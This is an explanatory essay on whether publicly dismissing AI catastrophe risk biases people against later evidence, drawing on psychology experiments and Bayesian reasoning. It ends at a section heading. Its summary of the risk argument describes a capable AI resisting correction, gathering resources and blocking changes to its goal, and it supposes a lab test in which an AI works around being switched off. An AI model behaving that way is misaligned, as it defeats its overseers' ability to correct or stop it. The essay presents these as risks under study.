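# How a public stance against AI risk can bias people against later arguments for it

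## What does it mean to say that a public stance biases someone against AI risk arguments?

AI risk arguments are arguments that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) divides them by how the catastrophe would happen. Some concern accidents and misuse. For example, an AI model with expert knowledge of pathogens might help a small group build a biological weapon that the group could not have made alone. The more prominent arguments concern AI systems whose goals conflict with human interests. Their reasoning is roughly that people find it hard to specify exactly what they want, so they might give a system the wrong goal. Whatever its goal, a system will reach it more easily if it keeps running, gathers resources and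 stops anyone from changing the goal, so a capable system will probably do those things. A system able to improve its own design might quickly overtake human intelligence. If its makers then noticed that they had given it the wrong goal, it would have both a reason to resist correction and the ability to succeed.

Many researchers and commentators find the arguments for AI risk unconvincing, and some have said so publicly and in strong terms. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, the computer scientist Yampolskiy (2021), who considers the danger real, quotes verdicts such as "pseudoscientific", "comical" and "magical thinking". Swoboda and colleagues note that critics mostly make their case in interviews, opinion pieces, blog posts and social media, and that very few have developed it in academic papers. The sceptical case therefore consists largely of public stances, meaning positions that people have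 stated under their own names to audiences that remember them. Someone who has publicly called the danger absurd has something to lose if it turns out to be real. The suspicion is that this prospect makes later arguments for the danger harder for them to accept.

### The claim as a chain of causes

Suppose a computer science professor tells a national newspaper in 2016 that fears of an AI catastrophe are science fiction, and people quote the line for years. In 2026 she comes across new evidence about the risk. She would lose standing if she accepted the risk now, because she would have to admit a mistake in front of people who remember it. Her public stance biases her if this threat to her standing makes her give the evidence less weight than she would have if she had never spoken to the newspaper.

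The claim is that she resists the later arguments because she took a public stance. An outsider can see only that she dismissed the risk in 2016 and is unimpressed by the arguments in 2026, which is also what we would expect if she had no bias. She may have thought the risk tiny in 2016 and may still think so for the same reasons. People who think a danger negligible are also the most likely to tell a newspaper so. Having dismissed AI risk would therefore correlate with resisting later arguments for it even if public statements had no effect on anybody.

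A public stance also doesn't always make it hard to change one's mind. Much depends on what the person said. Someone who called the idea of AI causing extinction ludicrous can't raise her estimate of the risk very far without contradicting herself. She could if she had argued only that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms, which Swoboda and colleagues call the Distraction Argument. She may also lose less standing than she fears. Some researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, have publicly described how they came to take the danger more seriously.

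The professor's reputational investment is the standing she expects to lose. It is easy to confuse with financial interest and loyalty to colleagues, and people often have a mixture of the three. A researcher who owns shares in an AI company has a reason to hope that the technology is safe even if he has never said a word about it, but he loses that reason when he sells. A researcher whose colleagues all consider AI risk silly would face their disapproval if he disagreed, whatever he had said before, and if they changed their minds, his loyalty would give him a reason to adopt the new view. The professor's newspaper quotation would stay on the record even if she sold any shares she owned or changed her friends. It would also stay there if other people changed their minds, though being wrong along with others is presumably less embarrassing than being wrong alone.

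### Distortion, silence and avoidance

Suppose the quotation does affect her. People who talk about "bias" in this setting often fail to distinguish between outcomes that have little in common except that embarrassment causes them.

A public stance against AI risk can affect how someone responds to later arguments in three ways. It can distort her private belief, so that she sincerely judges new evidence to be weak and would say so even on an anonymous form. It can also keep her from speaking publicly. She judges the evidence correctly, raises her estimate of the risk from 1% to 10% and mentions it to her husband, but doesn't tell the newspaper. In this case her reasoning is sound and only her public statements are out of date. Or it can lead her to avoid the subject. She declines the debate, skips the conference session and never opens the paper, so her opinion of what she has read may be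 reasonable, but she has read too little.

Different tests would detect these. An anonymous survey would expose silence, because her private answer would differ from her public one, but it would miss distortion. Asking her to explain the arguments she rejects would be a decent test for avoidance, but it wouldn't show what caused it. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025), a review of the psychological research, reports that people generally prefer information that suits them, and that researchers have seen this even in the diagnostic reasoning of clinical psychologists. Yet people also seek out unwelcome information to rebut it, so a sceptic who has read everything may be no more open-minded than one who has read nothing. Avoidance can also have an innocent cause. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) relays the suggestion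 that most people first meet a simple version of the case for AI risk, and that only those it persuades go on to the deeper versions. Someone who finds the simple version poor could stop there without being worried about her reputation.

### Motivated reasoning and belief perseverance

Distortion is the most contentious of these outcomes because it requires a person to be wrong about the quality of her own thinking. Psychologists call it motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence in a way shaped by what one would like to conclude. Kunda (1990) gives the standard account in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, defining a motive as any wish or preference about how a piece of reasoning turns out.

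On Kunda's account, people try to build a case that would convince a neutral observer, and they draw the conclusion they want only if they can build it. The conclusion they want influences which memories come to mind and which rules of inference seem to apply. They do not notice that if they had wanted a different conclusion, they would have found different memories and rules. The professor, on this account, remembers the failed predictions of earlier AI researchers and spots the small sample in the new experiment. These are fair points. She never thinks that she is rejecting the experiment because it would embarrass her, and she does not notice that she would have looked for other fair points if she had wanted it to succeed.

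Kunda noted that people still often accept unwelcome conclusions when the arguments for them are strong, and Hutmacher and colleagues add that motivated reasoning seems to be most common when information is ambiguous. Much of the case about future AI systems rests on analogy, extrapolation and theory, so judgments about it may be especially open to this bias. But having an audience doesn't always increase bias. In experiments that Kunda reviewed, people who expected to justify their judgments to others reasoned more carefully and showed less bias, provided they knew this before they saw the information. The professor may not get this benefit, because she gave her answer ten years before the evidence arrived.

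Belief perseverance is a different phenomenon that can occur without an audience. It means keeping a belief after learning that the evidence that produced it was worthless. Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, told students that they had succeeded or failed at an unfamiliar task, then explained that the results were random and fixed in advance. The students' impressions of their own ability persisted after the explanation. Since some had been told they failed, a wish to think well of oneself can hardly explain the whole effect. Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, found something similar with beliefs about other people. They gave participants two case studies suggesting either that people who take risks make better firefighters or that they make worse ones, then revealed that the cases were fictitious.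 Participants continued to believe what the cases had suggested.

None of these participants had a public reputation that depended on the answer. If the professor's 2016 view was based on an argument that has since failed, and she still holds that view, belief perseverance could explain her stubbornness even if her public stance in the newspaper had no effect.

### A benchmark for bias

To call someone's response to evidence too small, one needs some idea of the right size. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, supplies it. In its simplest form it uses odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

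posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds of a claim before the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose the claim is that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe, and the evidence is a laboratory test in which an AI system works around an attempt to switch it off. If that result is four times as probable when the claim is true as when it is false, its likelihood ratio is 4.

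Suppose the professor and a colleague both see this evidence. The professor starts at 1%, which is odds of 1 to 99. Multiplying by 4 gives 4 to 99, or a probability of about 3.9%. The colleague starts at 30%, which is odds of 3 to 7, and ends at 12 to 7, or about 63%. The colleague now thinks the claim is more likely than not, while the professor still considers it very improbable and would seem to a casual listener not to have moved. The gap between them has grown from 29 percentage points to about 59, even though both have followed the rule exactly. The colleague's odds were about 42 times the professor's before the test and still are afterwards.

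If the professor were biased, they would treat the same evidence as if its likelihood ratio were 1.3, and so end at about 1.3% instead of 3.9%. That difference is weak grounds for an accusation of bias, since both figures mean "very unlikely" and a reader couldn't tell them apart from a newspaper interview. But the difference becomes large as evidence accumulates. Someone who starts at 1% and sees independent pieces of evidence that each deserve a ratio of 4 should pass 50% on the fourth piece, but would need eighteen pieces if they treated each ratio as 1.3.

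In *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, the legal scholar Kahan (2016) used the same formula to distinguish motivated reasoning from confirmation bias. In confirmation bias, a person's existing belief determines how much weight she gives to new evidence, whereas in motivated reasoning, some goal other than the truth determines it. The two are easily confused because the goal and the existing belief usually favour the same conclusion. Kahan focused on the goal of agreeing with one's political group, which is a form of loyalty, so his model also applies to reputational investment, but his findings about political groups may not.

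Hutmacher and colleagues say the whole field struggles to separate what people want to be true from what they already believe, because the two generally coincide. They describe a 2024 experiment by Celniker and Ditto that tried to do so. Participants said whether they thought a policy worked and whether they supported it, then judged the methods of an invented study. Only some of them knew its results. Wishes and prior beliefs both contributed to biased judgments. The reviewers concede that this does not quite settle the matter, because people may believe something partly because they want it to be true.

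A further problem with the benchmark, and a serious one for AI, is that nobody knows the correct likelihood ratio of a laboratory test for a catastrophe that has never happened. If the professor thinks the researchers set up the test to produce a dramatic result, 1.3 may be a reasonable figure, and a colleague who insists on 4 may be wrong. If we measured her bias against the colleague's number, we would count any disagreement between them as bias. We should instead compare her ratio with the one she would have assigned if she had never given the interview. We can't observe that for a single person, but we can estimate it with a large enough group by having some people state a view before the evidence arrives and others not.

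### Who has made the claim about AI

The closest claims in the literature on AI scepticism are in two surveys, both written by people who think the sceptics are wrong. Yampolskiy sorted sceptics by the cause of their scepticism: people with no training in the field, AI researchers whose expertise lies outside safety, professional debunkers, people who have not read the literature, people who have met only weak versions of the arguments, and people with a conflict of interest. He included reputation in the last group, writing that those whose career, reputation, funding, prestige and stock options depend on the unobstructed development of AI will find it very difficult to accept that their product may be unsafe.

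This is close to the claim about public stances, but the reputation Yampolskiy had in mind depends on the technology's success. A researcher would have just as much of that reputation at stake without ever having said anything about catastrophe, while a philosopher who had mocked the idea for years but built nothing would have none.

Yampolskiy offered analogies as evidence. Tobacco companies assured the public that cigarettes were safe, oil companies denied the link between fossil fuels and climate change, and Upton Sinclair remarked that it is hard to get a man to understand something when his salary depends on not understanding it. Sinclair's remark describes a distorted belief, but by Yampolskiy's own account the oil companies knew better, so their case shows silence or deception rather than biased judgment. He also mentioned optimism bias and confirmation bias, and quoted another researcher,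 Seth Baum, who suggested that the prospect of machines outperforming people threatens people's sense of self-worth. These hypotheses are reasonable, but he did not test them on any sceptics. To his credit, he acknowledged a bias of his own, since a safety researcher benefits when the field of AI safety flourishes.

Two years later, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reviewed a much larger collection of sceptical arguments. They say in their introduction that they will implicitly reveal the critics' motivations, but later write that they cannot in good faith comment on whether any sceptic has an ulterior motive, and invite readers to consider the question for both sides of the debate. When they discuss reputation directly, they describe scientists who might sound the alarm but fear losing funds or respectability if they do. That fear is about speaking up for the first time. It would keep worried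 scientists silent, but it gives no reason to think that people who have already dismissed the risk misjudge the evidence.

The main objection to both surveys is that they explain why sceptics are wrong before showing that they are. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy say they will classify scepticism by the type of mistaken thinking involved, and some of their category titles include the word "illusion". Yampolskiy defined AI risk denial as denial, dismissal or unwarranted doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus on AI risk. But the consensus he described was centred on the AI safety community, whose members mostly joined because they already took the risk seriously. When sceptics appealed to the opinion of AI researchers at large, he disputed their account of that opinion and added that majorities do not decide facts. He did allow that the evidence about future superintelligent systems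 is weaker, and that "skepticism" is a fairer word there than "denial".

The surveys do answer the arguments they list, and some of the answers are good. For instance, an AI system does not need to be conscious to be dangerous, so a sceptic who dismisses the risk because machines are not conscious has made a mistake. But many of the other answers support taking precautions without showing that the sceptic has misjudged the probability. One sceptical argument is that there is no evidence that a superintelligent machine would wish to harm anyone. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that there is no evidence for either side, and that even a small chance of human extinction calls for precautions. That may well be right as a policy, but our professor could accept all of it and still put the probability at 1%.

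Swoboda and colleagues took the opposite approach. They rewrote the popular sceptical arguments as premises and conclusions and checked whether they held up, regardless of who had made them. For example, they found no evidence that talk of existential risk has increased investment in AI, which is a premise of the Distraction Argument. Even a clear result like this doesn't show that a public stance biased anyone, because people make bad arguments for many reasons, most of which have nothing to do with saving face. To show that, researchers would have to compare sceptics who had stated their doubts publicly with equally doubtful people who had kept theirs private. Neither survey of AI risk scepticism makes that comparison.

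## Does taking a position change how people treat later evidence?

Psychologists and economists have run such comparisons for decades, on more ordinary questions than the future of AI. They have had some people state a view while others kept quiet, or randomly assigned people a side to argue, and then observed how everyone responded to new information. These studies have found two effects. A commitment effect occurs when having already stated a view makes people respond less to new evidence. Self-persuasion occurs when people come to believe a position because they have to argue for it. A computer scientist who writes a newspaper column dismissing AI risk could be subject to both.

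Both effects may occur without an audience. If people hold on to an opinion they have told nobody as firmly as one they have published, fear of embarrassment isn't the reason, and sceptics who spoke out are no more biased than those who kept quiet. It makes sense to look first at people who had no audience, then at what changes when people have one.

### Beliefs with no audience

Ross and colleagues ran two experiments on belief perseverance with 204 female students. The task was to tell genuine suicide notes from false ones, which supposedly measured sensitivity to other people. In the second experiment, other students watched and listened while a performer received a false score and then learned the truth about it. Like the performers, these observers kept their impression of the performer's ability, even though the score was not about them and they had no pride to defend. A fuller debriefing,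 in which the experimenters explained how discredited impressions linger, generally corrected the performers' views of themselves.

In the second experiment of the firefighter study by Anderson and colleagues, writing an explanation of the pattern undid most of the effect of later learning that the cases were invented. The 60 students, half of whom had read each version of the cases, predicted how often successful and unsuccessful firefighters would choose the risky option in new situations. Among students who never learned that the cases were invented, the two groups' predictions differed by about 81 percentage points. Among those who did learn it, the difference was 36 points if they had not written an explanation first and about 68 points if they had.

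The students all gave their predictions anonymously. They had earlier marked on a scale what pattern they saw in the cases, but Anderson and colleagues thought it unlikely that the students were only trying to be consistent with that mark, partly because an earlier study without the scale had produced the same result. They suggest instead that once a student has imagined the bold firefighter running into a burning building while the cautious one stands by, that explanation seems plausible even without the case that prompted it. They add that this can be reasonable, since a bad example can lead someone to notice a real cause. But the students couldn't all be right, because they ended up with opposite beliefs depending on which fictional cases they happened to read.

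Someone who explains to a journalist why machines will never threaten humanity has done much the same thing as those students. Giving the explanation might entrench the belief, even if the newspaper never publishes what they said.

### Committing to an estimate

A purer test of commitment would have people state a view without explaining it. In Falk and Zimmermann's *Preferences for Consistency* (2011), 54 students were paid for how accurately they estimated the number of peas in a bowl, which held 3,000. First, 28 of them wrote down an estimate, which the experimenter came round and recorded, while the other 26 looked at the bowl for about as long but wrote nothing. Everyone then read that another group's average estimate had been 2,615 and that such averages are often close to the truth. Only the estimate they gave after reading this counted for their pay.

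The hint of 2,615 was at least as close to the truth as the first estimates of 23 of the 28 students who had committed themselves. Yet only about 28% of the committed students ended within 300 peas of the hint, compared with 54% of the students who had written nothing. Many of the committed students barely changed their first number. On average, their final estimates were 512 peas further from the truth than the other group's, and they earned less as a result. The 512 figure is rough, because there were only 54 students and their final estimates ranged from 500 to 5,800, but the direction of the result is reasonably clear.

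Falk and Zimmermann considered whether the committed students had tried harder and so had good reason to trust their own guess. If so, they should have finished closer to the truth, but they finished further away. Falk and Zimmermann also distinguished the effect from anchoring, in which an arbitrary number pulls people's estimates towards it, because here the students had chosen the number themselves. This argument is less convincing, since a number someone has just written down could exert the same pull even if they had no wish to be consistent. The comparison also assumes that the students who wrote nothing had formed an estimate. Some may have had only a vague impression that there were a lot of peas, and adopted the number on the sheet. In that case, the harm came from making up one's mind rather than from writing the estimate down, and a sceptic with a firm private opinion would be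 affected too.

Their explanation takes the form of a small mathematical model. A person chooses twice between two options, one of which is right. Competent people know which it is and never switch. Everyone else has only clues to go on, and the second clue may contradict the first. Switching therefore gives a person away as someone who didn't know. A person whose clues conflict will repeat the original choice whenever

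α × β ≥ 1 − 2l

Here α is the share of people who are competent, β is how much the person cares about looking competent (where being right is worth 1), and l is the probability, given both clues, that the original choice was right. Suppose half of all people are competent and the new clue has cut the original choice's chance of being right to 30%. The right-hand side is 0.4, so the person will stick to the original choice if looking competent is worth at least 0.8 times as much as being right. If the chance falls to 5%, looking competent has to be worth 1.8 times as much. So even a vain person will switch if the evidence is strong enough.

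The person in this model correctly applies Bayes' rule to both clues, concludes that their first choice was probably wrong, and repeats it anyway. In the terms used earlier for the professor, this is silence without distorted belief. Falk and Zimmermann also allow for a more private version, in which people are their own audience. They forget the reasons for their choices and later judge their own competence by whether they were consistent.

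The later journal article, *Information Processing and Commitment* (Falk and Zimmermann, 2018), emphasizes the private explanation. It reports that having to write down a first estimate substantially reduced the accuracy of people's final beliefs, and finds that an internal desire to act consistently explains the effect well. Such a desire would operate even if nobody could check, so on this reading the first estimates in the pea study would have reduced accuracy just as much if the experimenter had never seen them.

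A statement can also affect later opinions when no new evidence arrives. In a survey of 95 students for the 2011 paper, 92% of those who read about a horrible murder approved of locking the murderer up for life, compared with 68% of those who had first said whether even dangerous criminals deserve a second chance. Some of them may have wanted to be consistent, but the first question could also have reminded them of the case for mercy. In a cleaner example from the same paper, students said on a questionnaire how much of €15 they would give to charity. When they later had real money to give, they gave €5.38 on average, compared with €7.63 among students who hadn't been asked. About two-thirds of those who had named a sum gave exactly that amount.

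In the pea experiment, everyone was given the hint. Outside laboratories, people have to find their own information, and commitment also affects what they choose to read. Jonas, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues had participants make a preliminary decision and then choose further reading about it. Participants preferred material that supported their decision, and more strongly when the items came one at a time than when they could see the whole list. The researchers attributed this to heightened commitment, because people who take items one at a time keep returning to their decision. News about AI also comes one item at a time. A related bias appears in how people judge what they have read. Schultze (2012) studied people deciding whether to put more money into a failing venture, and found that those responsible for starting it evaluated information about it in a way that favoured continuing, which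 partly explained why they invested more.

### Does an audience add anything to a written record?

So far, commitment seems to have an effect even without much of an audience. Testing whether an audience makes that effect worse requires people to record the same judgment privately and publicly. The closest test is a 1955 experiment by Deutsch and Gerard, *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*. They asked 101 students to say which of three lines matched a fourth in length. The task was easy, but on 24 of 36 trials each student first learned that three other people had all chosen the same wrong line. The wrong answers came either from accomplices in the room or, in the anonymous version, from lights on a panel that the student believed other participants controlled. Deutsch and Gerard counted how often the students went along with the wrong answer.

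The experimenters varied what the students did with their own judgment before learning what the others had chosen. Some students didn't write it down. Some wrote it on a toy pad with a plastic sheet, which they lifted after each trial to erase the writing, and the experimenters made it clear that nobody else would ever know what it said. Others wrote it on ordinary paper, which they didn't sign and later threw away. The rest wrote it on paper and signed it, knowing they would hand it to the experimenter.

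| What students did with their own judgment | Wrong answers, anonymous version (of 24) | Wrong answers, face to face (of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded nothing | 5.92 | 7.08 |
| Wrote it on the pad and erased it | 3.90 | not tried |
| Wrote it on unsigned paper | 1.37 | 1.67 |
| Wrote it on signed paper and handed it in | 1.38 | 2.52 |

Writing a judgment down helped people resist the group, and writing it on paper helped much more than writing it on the pad. Signing the paper and handing it in didn't help any further. In the anonymous version, the students who signed and those who didn't had almost identical results. Face to face, the students who signed gave in to the group slightly more often.

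Taken at face value, this result counts against the idea that public statements are especially binding. Deutsch and Gerard resisted that conclusion. They had a "hunch" that the students with unsigned paper had felt as if they were on record, because somebody could in principle have read their answers. The pad would then be the only truly private condition, and the drop from 3.90 errors to about 1.4 would be the effect of publicity. This is a reasonable guess, but the pad also differed from the paper in another way. Students using paper could see their earlier answers, while students using the pad had erased theirs. A lasting record may strengthen commitment because the person who made it can see it. Deutsch and Gerard did not test their guess, and with 11 to 13 students in most conditions, they could easily have missed a modest effect of signing.

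If publicity makes a position harder to abandon, a researcher who has published a dismissal of AI risk should be harder to persuade than one who has only thought it. If the lasting record is what matters, a private diary would be as binding as a newspaper column. Even the signed condition was far less public than a newspaper column, since only one experimenter collected the line judgments, while a column can have thousands of readers and opponents can quote it later.

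In another variation, Deutsch and Gerard told some students in the anonymous version that they belonged to a team, and that the most accurate teams would win theatre tickets. These students had recorded no answers beforehand. They went along with wrong answers 12.47 times on average, about twice as often as similar students without a team, even though doing so could only hurt their team's score. Nearly half later mentioned feeling an obligation to the others. Pressure from colleagues can evidently be powerful even when nobody has taken a stance.

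The students who wrote their answers down were also more accurate than the others, which is the opposite of what happened with the peas. The later information was misleading in this case, so ignoring it helped them. Commitment makes people respond less to what they learn next, and whether that hurts them depends on the quality of what they learn. A public sceptic of AI risk would resist bad arguments for it as well as good ones.

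### Arguing a side chosen by lot

Public sceptics usually write essays, give talks and argue with opponents rather than just state a number, and they usually believed their case before they argued for it. To isolate the effect of arguing, researchers need people who argue hard for positions they didn't choose, such as competitors in debating tournaments.

Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments, two in person and two online. The study covered 19 motions on subjects such as housing, geoengineering and breaking up technology companies. In each round, the organisers announced a motion and randomly assigned debaters to argue for or against it. The debaters had 15 minutes to prepare, without looking anything up, and then debated for an hour in front of judges. They answered questions at the start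 of the tournament, between preparing and debating, and after the debate. Because the sides were assigned at random, any systematic difference between them would have to come from the task of arguing. The debaters knew the assignment was random, so they couldn't treat it as a hint about which side was correct.

The researchers used three measures. The first was belief in factual claims that would help one side. For a motion regretting freedom of movement in the EU, for example, debaters estimated the probability that more than 35% of British respondents to a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages for the UK in Europe's border-free area. The second was confidence in the position. Debaters estimated how likely it was that teams arguing for the motion would win most of the *other* debates in that round, so their confidence in their own skill would not affect the answer. Debaters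 could win cash prizes for accuracy on both questions. For the third measure, they divided real money between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion.

The two sides held the same factual beliefs at the start of the tournament. After 15 minutes of preparation, they were 7.2 percentage points apart on the facts and 5.9 points apart on who would win the other debates. Each gap is about a quarter of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers spread. Their charity decisions barely differed at that stage, and the difference could easily have been due to chance. The average effect across the three measures was 0.18 standard deviations, about 21% of the average in the seven laboratory studies that Schwardmann and colleagues used for comparison. They suspect the laboratory effects were larger because researchers picked topics with plenty of room for bias and journals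 preferred striking results.

A gap of 7 points is small for one person on one question, and a reader of a single newspaper interview would never notice it. If a neutral reasoner would say 50% and each side moves equally far from that, one side ends up at about 53.6% and the other at 46.4%. Being told to argue a side then has the same effect as a piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1.15. But this gap developed between the two sides in only 15 minutes, over positions the debaters had been assigned by chance and would probably never have to defend again.

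The gap opened before the debaters had spoken in public. They knew they would soon have an audience, but they had made no public statement to be consistent with. They also wouldn't lose face if the motion turned out to be mistaken, since everybody knew they hadn't chosen their side. Self-persuasion therefore doesn't depend on having a reputation tied to the position. A researcher who agreed to argue against AI risk at a conference could come away slightly more sceptical of it, even if the programme said that the organisers had assigned the sides by coin toss.

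#### What an hour of opposing arguments did

An hour of debate did not bring the sides measurably closer together, even though everyone had heard the same arguments by the end. After the debates, the gap in factual beliefs was 5.1 points and the gap in confidence was 7.9, and the charity decisions now differed measurably as well. None of these gaps changed enough during the debates to rule out chance. Schwardmann and colleagues acknowledge that they could have missed a modest change, but they had about a 79% chance of detecting a halving of the gap in factual beliefs.

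The debaters did take in the other side's arguments. In the online tournaments, the number of opposing arguments they could list rose from 2.8 to 3.5 on average. Their ordinary political disagreements also narrowed. Before the debates, left-leaning and right-leaning debaters differed on the facts by 4.6 points in the direction their politics would suggest, but afterwards they differed by only 1.4. So what they heard could change their minds, and it did where it didn't conflict with the role they were playing. The researchers take this to mean that disagreement persists when people have to keep advocating for one side.

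Larger prizes for accuracy didn't reliably reduce the bias either. In the online tournaments, the prize for an accurate answer was sometimes €5 and sometimes €50. The larger prize didn't change the gap in factual beliefs between the two sides. It seemed to reduce the gap in confidence from about 9 points to 5, but the data are too noisy to tell whether that reduction was real. This makes it less likely that the debaters were just talking up their side while privately knowing better, since doing so would have put a €50 prize at risk. The gap in factual beliefs among the most experienced debaters was less than half that among the others, but their gap in confidence was no smaller. When asked to predict the answers, the tournament judges expected the two sides to differ by roughly as much as they did, so people in the debating world evidently know about the bias but still have it.

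#### One-sided preparation

The debaters spent those 15 minutes mostly thinking of reasons why they were right. On average, they came up with almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. That is reasonable preparation for a debate, but it becomes a mistake when debaters later weigh up the arguments and forget that they looked mainly for one kind. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that this imbalance accounts for 14% of the gap in factual beliefs, 44% of the gap in confidence and 58% of the (very small) gap in donations. These shares are less secure than the main results because the study did not randomly assign debaters to think of more or fewer arguments. Most of the shift in factual beliefs also remains unexplained.

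Taking a side can change how people read evidence. In a 1995 experiment by Babcock and others, 94 people took part in a mock lawsuit. Some learned which party they would represent before reading the case file, and others only afterwards. Opponents who knew their side while reading disagreed much more about what a fair settlement would be and what the judge would award. In a 2019 replication by other researchers, the effect was about half as large but still considerable. A public sceptic of AI risk is in the position of the people who knew their side first, because they already have a position to defend when they read each new paper on the subject.

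### Cognitive dissonance

The classic theory behind many of these effects is cognitive dissonance, which the psychologist Leon Festinger proposed in 1957. He argued that holding two conflicting thoughts is unpleasant, and that people try to relieve the discomfort, often by changing whichever thought is easiest to change. For example, a scientist who thinks of herself as careful would be uncomfortable admitting that she told a newspaper something false about the most important question in her field. Since she can't undo the interview, she can relieve the discomfort by deciding that the new evidence is poor.

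The best-known support comes from getting people to say things they don't believe. In 1959 Festinger and Carlsmith had students do a boring task, then paid some of them $1 or $20 to tell someone else that it was enjoyable. On a scale from −5 to 5, the students paid $1 later rated the task 1.8 points more interesting than unpaid students did, and those paid $20 rated it only 0.4 points more interesting. According to cognitive dissonance theory, $20 was a good enough reason to lie but $1 was not, so the students paid $1 eased their discomfort by deciding that the task hadn't been so dull.

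Later researchers mostly varied choice instead of payment. They asked students to write an essay against their own opinion, such as one in favour of higher tuition fees. They stressed to some students that writing it was voluntary and simply instructed the others to do it. The volunteers usually moved further towards the view in the essay, because they couldn't attribute writing it to an instruction. If that is true, it matters for public stances on AI risk, because almost all public sceptics chose to state their views.

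But the experiments were small. One from 1983 had 10 people in each condition and reported an effect of 2.4 standard deviations, several times what is typical in social psychology. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues repeated it, with improvements, in 39 laboratories in 19 countries with 4,898 participants (*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, 2024). Some participants wrote an essay against their own view after being told they could refuse, some were instructed to write one, and others wrote about a neutral topic.

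In the largest test so far, people who wrote against their own view moved towards the view they had argued for, compared with people who wrote on a neutral topic. Whether they did so by choice or on instruction made no detectable difference to their final attitudes. The test therefore failed to replicate the effect of choice, which had been the most popular evidence that discomfort about one's own free actions drives the change.

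Critics objected that the instructed participants hadn't felt very constrained. These participants rated their freedom around the middle of the scale, perhaps because modern consent forms keep telling people that they may leave. If so, both groups may have felt dissonance, and comparing them would show nothing. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, accept that this is a reason for caution, but note that instructed participants in nine earlier studies had felt even freer, and the researchers still presented the results as support for dissonance theory. They also list about a hundred earlier studies of this kind, most of which had fewer than 25 people per condition and none of which had been registered in advance. They don't claim to have refuted the theory, but they worry that its defenders can explain away almost any result, since people might relieve their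 discomfort in some way nobody measured.

Cognitive dissonance could explain the change that did occur. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, Sleegers says the change tends to support the theory's core hypothesis. A simpler explanation would work as well. A student writing an essay in favour of higher fees has to think of reasons for them, and some of those reasons may turn out to be decent. The debaters did the same in their 15 minutes of preparation, and this shifted their beliefs even though none of them was deliberately contradicting their own convictions. The two explanations have different implications for public sceptics of AI risk. If discomfort is the cause, the bias should be worst in people who feel personally responsible for having misled the public. If one-sided thinking is the cause, it should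 be worst in those who have spent the most time building the case, including ghostwriters and press officers who are never named.

### From an afternoon to a career

Nearly all these measurements took place within about an hour of the commitment, and the longest follow-up in the studies described here was a day later. At the end of the online tournaments, Schwardmann and colleagues asked debaters again about the facts behind the motions they had argued, and found that the gap was still about 80% as large as it had been right after the debates. The debaters had argued at least one unrelated motion in the meantime, so the effect isn't just a passing mood. But we can't infer from a one-day follow-up that it would last ten years.

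The bias from taking a public position could last or fade over time. Someone who gives the same talk every month keeps preparing the same one-sided case. If the debates do show that continued advocacy keeps disagreement alive, the bias should last as long as the person keeps giving the talk. But people also forget what they said, and changed circumstances can make it easier to change their minds. Falk and Zimmermann note that sticking to an old choice is no sign of strength once circumstances have clearly changed. The AI systems of 2026 differ so much from those of 2016 that a sceptic could revise an old opinion without conceding that it was foolish at the time.

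Most participants in these experiments were students with no expertise in peas, firefighting or the length of lines. An expert's extra knowledge can help them correct a mistake, but it can also help them defend it. Most importantly, hardly any participants had a reputation that depended on the answer. A student who misjudged a bowl of peas lost only a few euros.

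## What does it cost to change one's mind in public?

An expert who abandons a public stance on AI risk could lose much more than a few euros. Journalists, employers and policymakers can't judge the subject for themselves, so they judge the experts, partly by their records. They may think less of an expert who changes position, even if they don't value consistency for its own sake and are glad the expert now holds the right view.

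### Why a reversal looks bad

Suppose half of the experts on a yes-or-no question are able and half are weak, and the audience can't tell which are which. At first, able experts answer correctly 80% of the time and weak experts 50% of the time. Later, all the experts learn the truth and report it honestly, so only those who were wrong at first change their answers.

Out of 100 able experts and 100 weak ones, 80 able and 50 weak experts keep their first view, so an expert who keeps it has an 80/130 chance of being able, or about 62%. The other 20 able and 50 weak experts reverse, so an expert who reverses has a 20/70 chance of being able, or about 29%. Everyone who reversed has been honest and now has the right answer, but the audience is still correct to think less of them because it knows they were wrong the first time.

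This gives an expert who has discovered her mistake a reason to hide it. An audience that expects honesty will be 62% confident that she is able if she stands firm, and 29% confident if she reverses. Standing firm helps her less if other experts are hiding mistakes too, but she still has a reason to do it. If half of those who were wrong stood firm, the 62% would fall to about 55%. If nearly all of them did, it would fall to about 50%, still 21 points higher than if she admitted the mistake. Like the person in Falk and Zimmermann's model, she can stand firm without deceiving herself.

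The temptation to stand firm is weaker if the audience is going to find out who was right. Once it knows the answer, its confidence in her falls to 29% whether or not she admits her first view was wrong. Standing firm therefore gains her 33 points only if the audience never finds out, so with a 90% chance of discovery, the average gain is about 3 points. An audience might also take 10 more points off anyone still defending the wrong answer when the truth came out. Standing firm would then benefit her only if the chance of discovery were below about 77%.

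With AI risk, the audience may never find out who was right. A catastrophe would settle the question, but by then few people would care what a sceptic had said in public years earlier. If no catastrophe happens, someone who put the risk at 1% and someone who put it at 10% can both say that events were consistent with their estimate. Narrower claims are easier to check. A single laboratory test could refute the claim that no AI system would ever work around an attempt to switch it off, so a sceptic who had made that claim would have much less to gain from standing firm.

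### Do people value consistency, and do others anticipate it?

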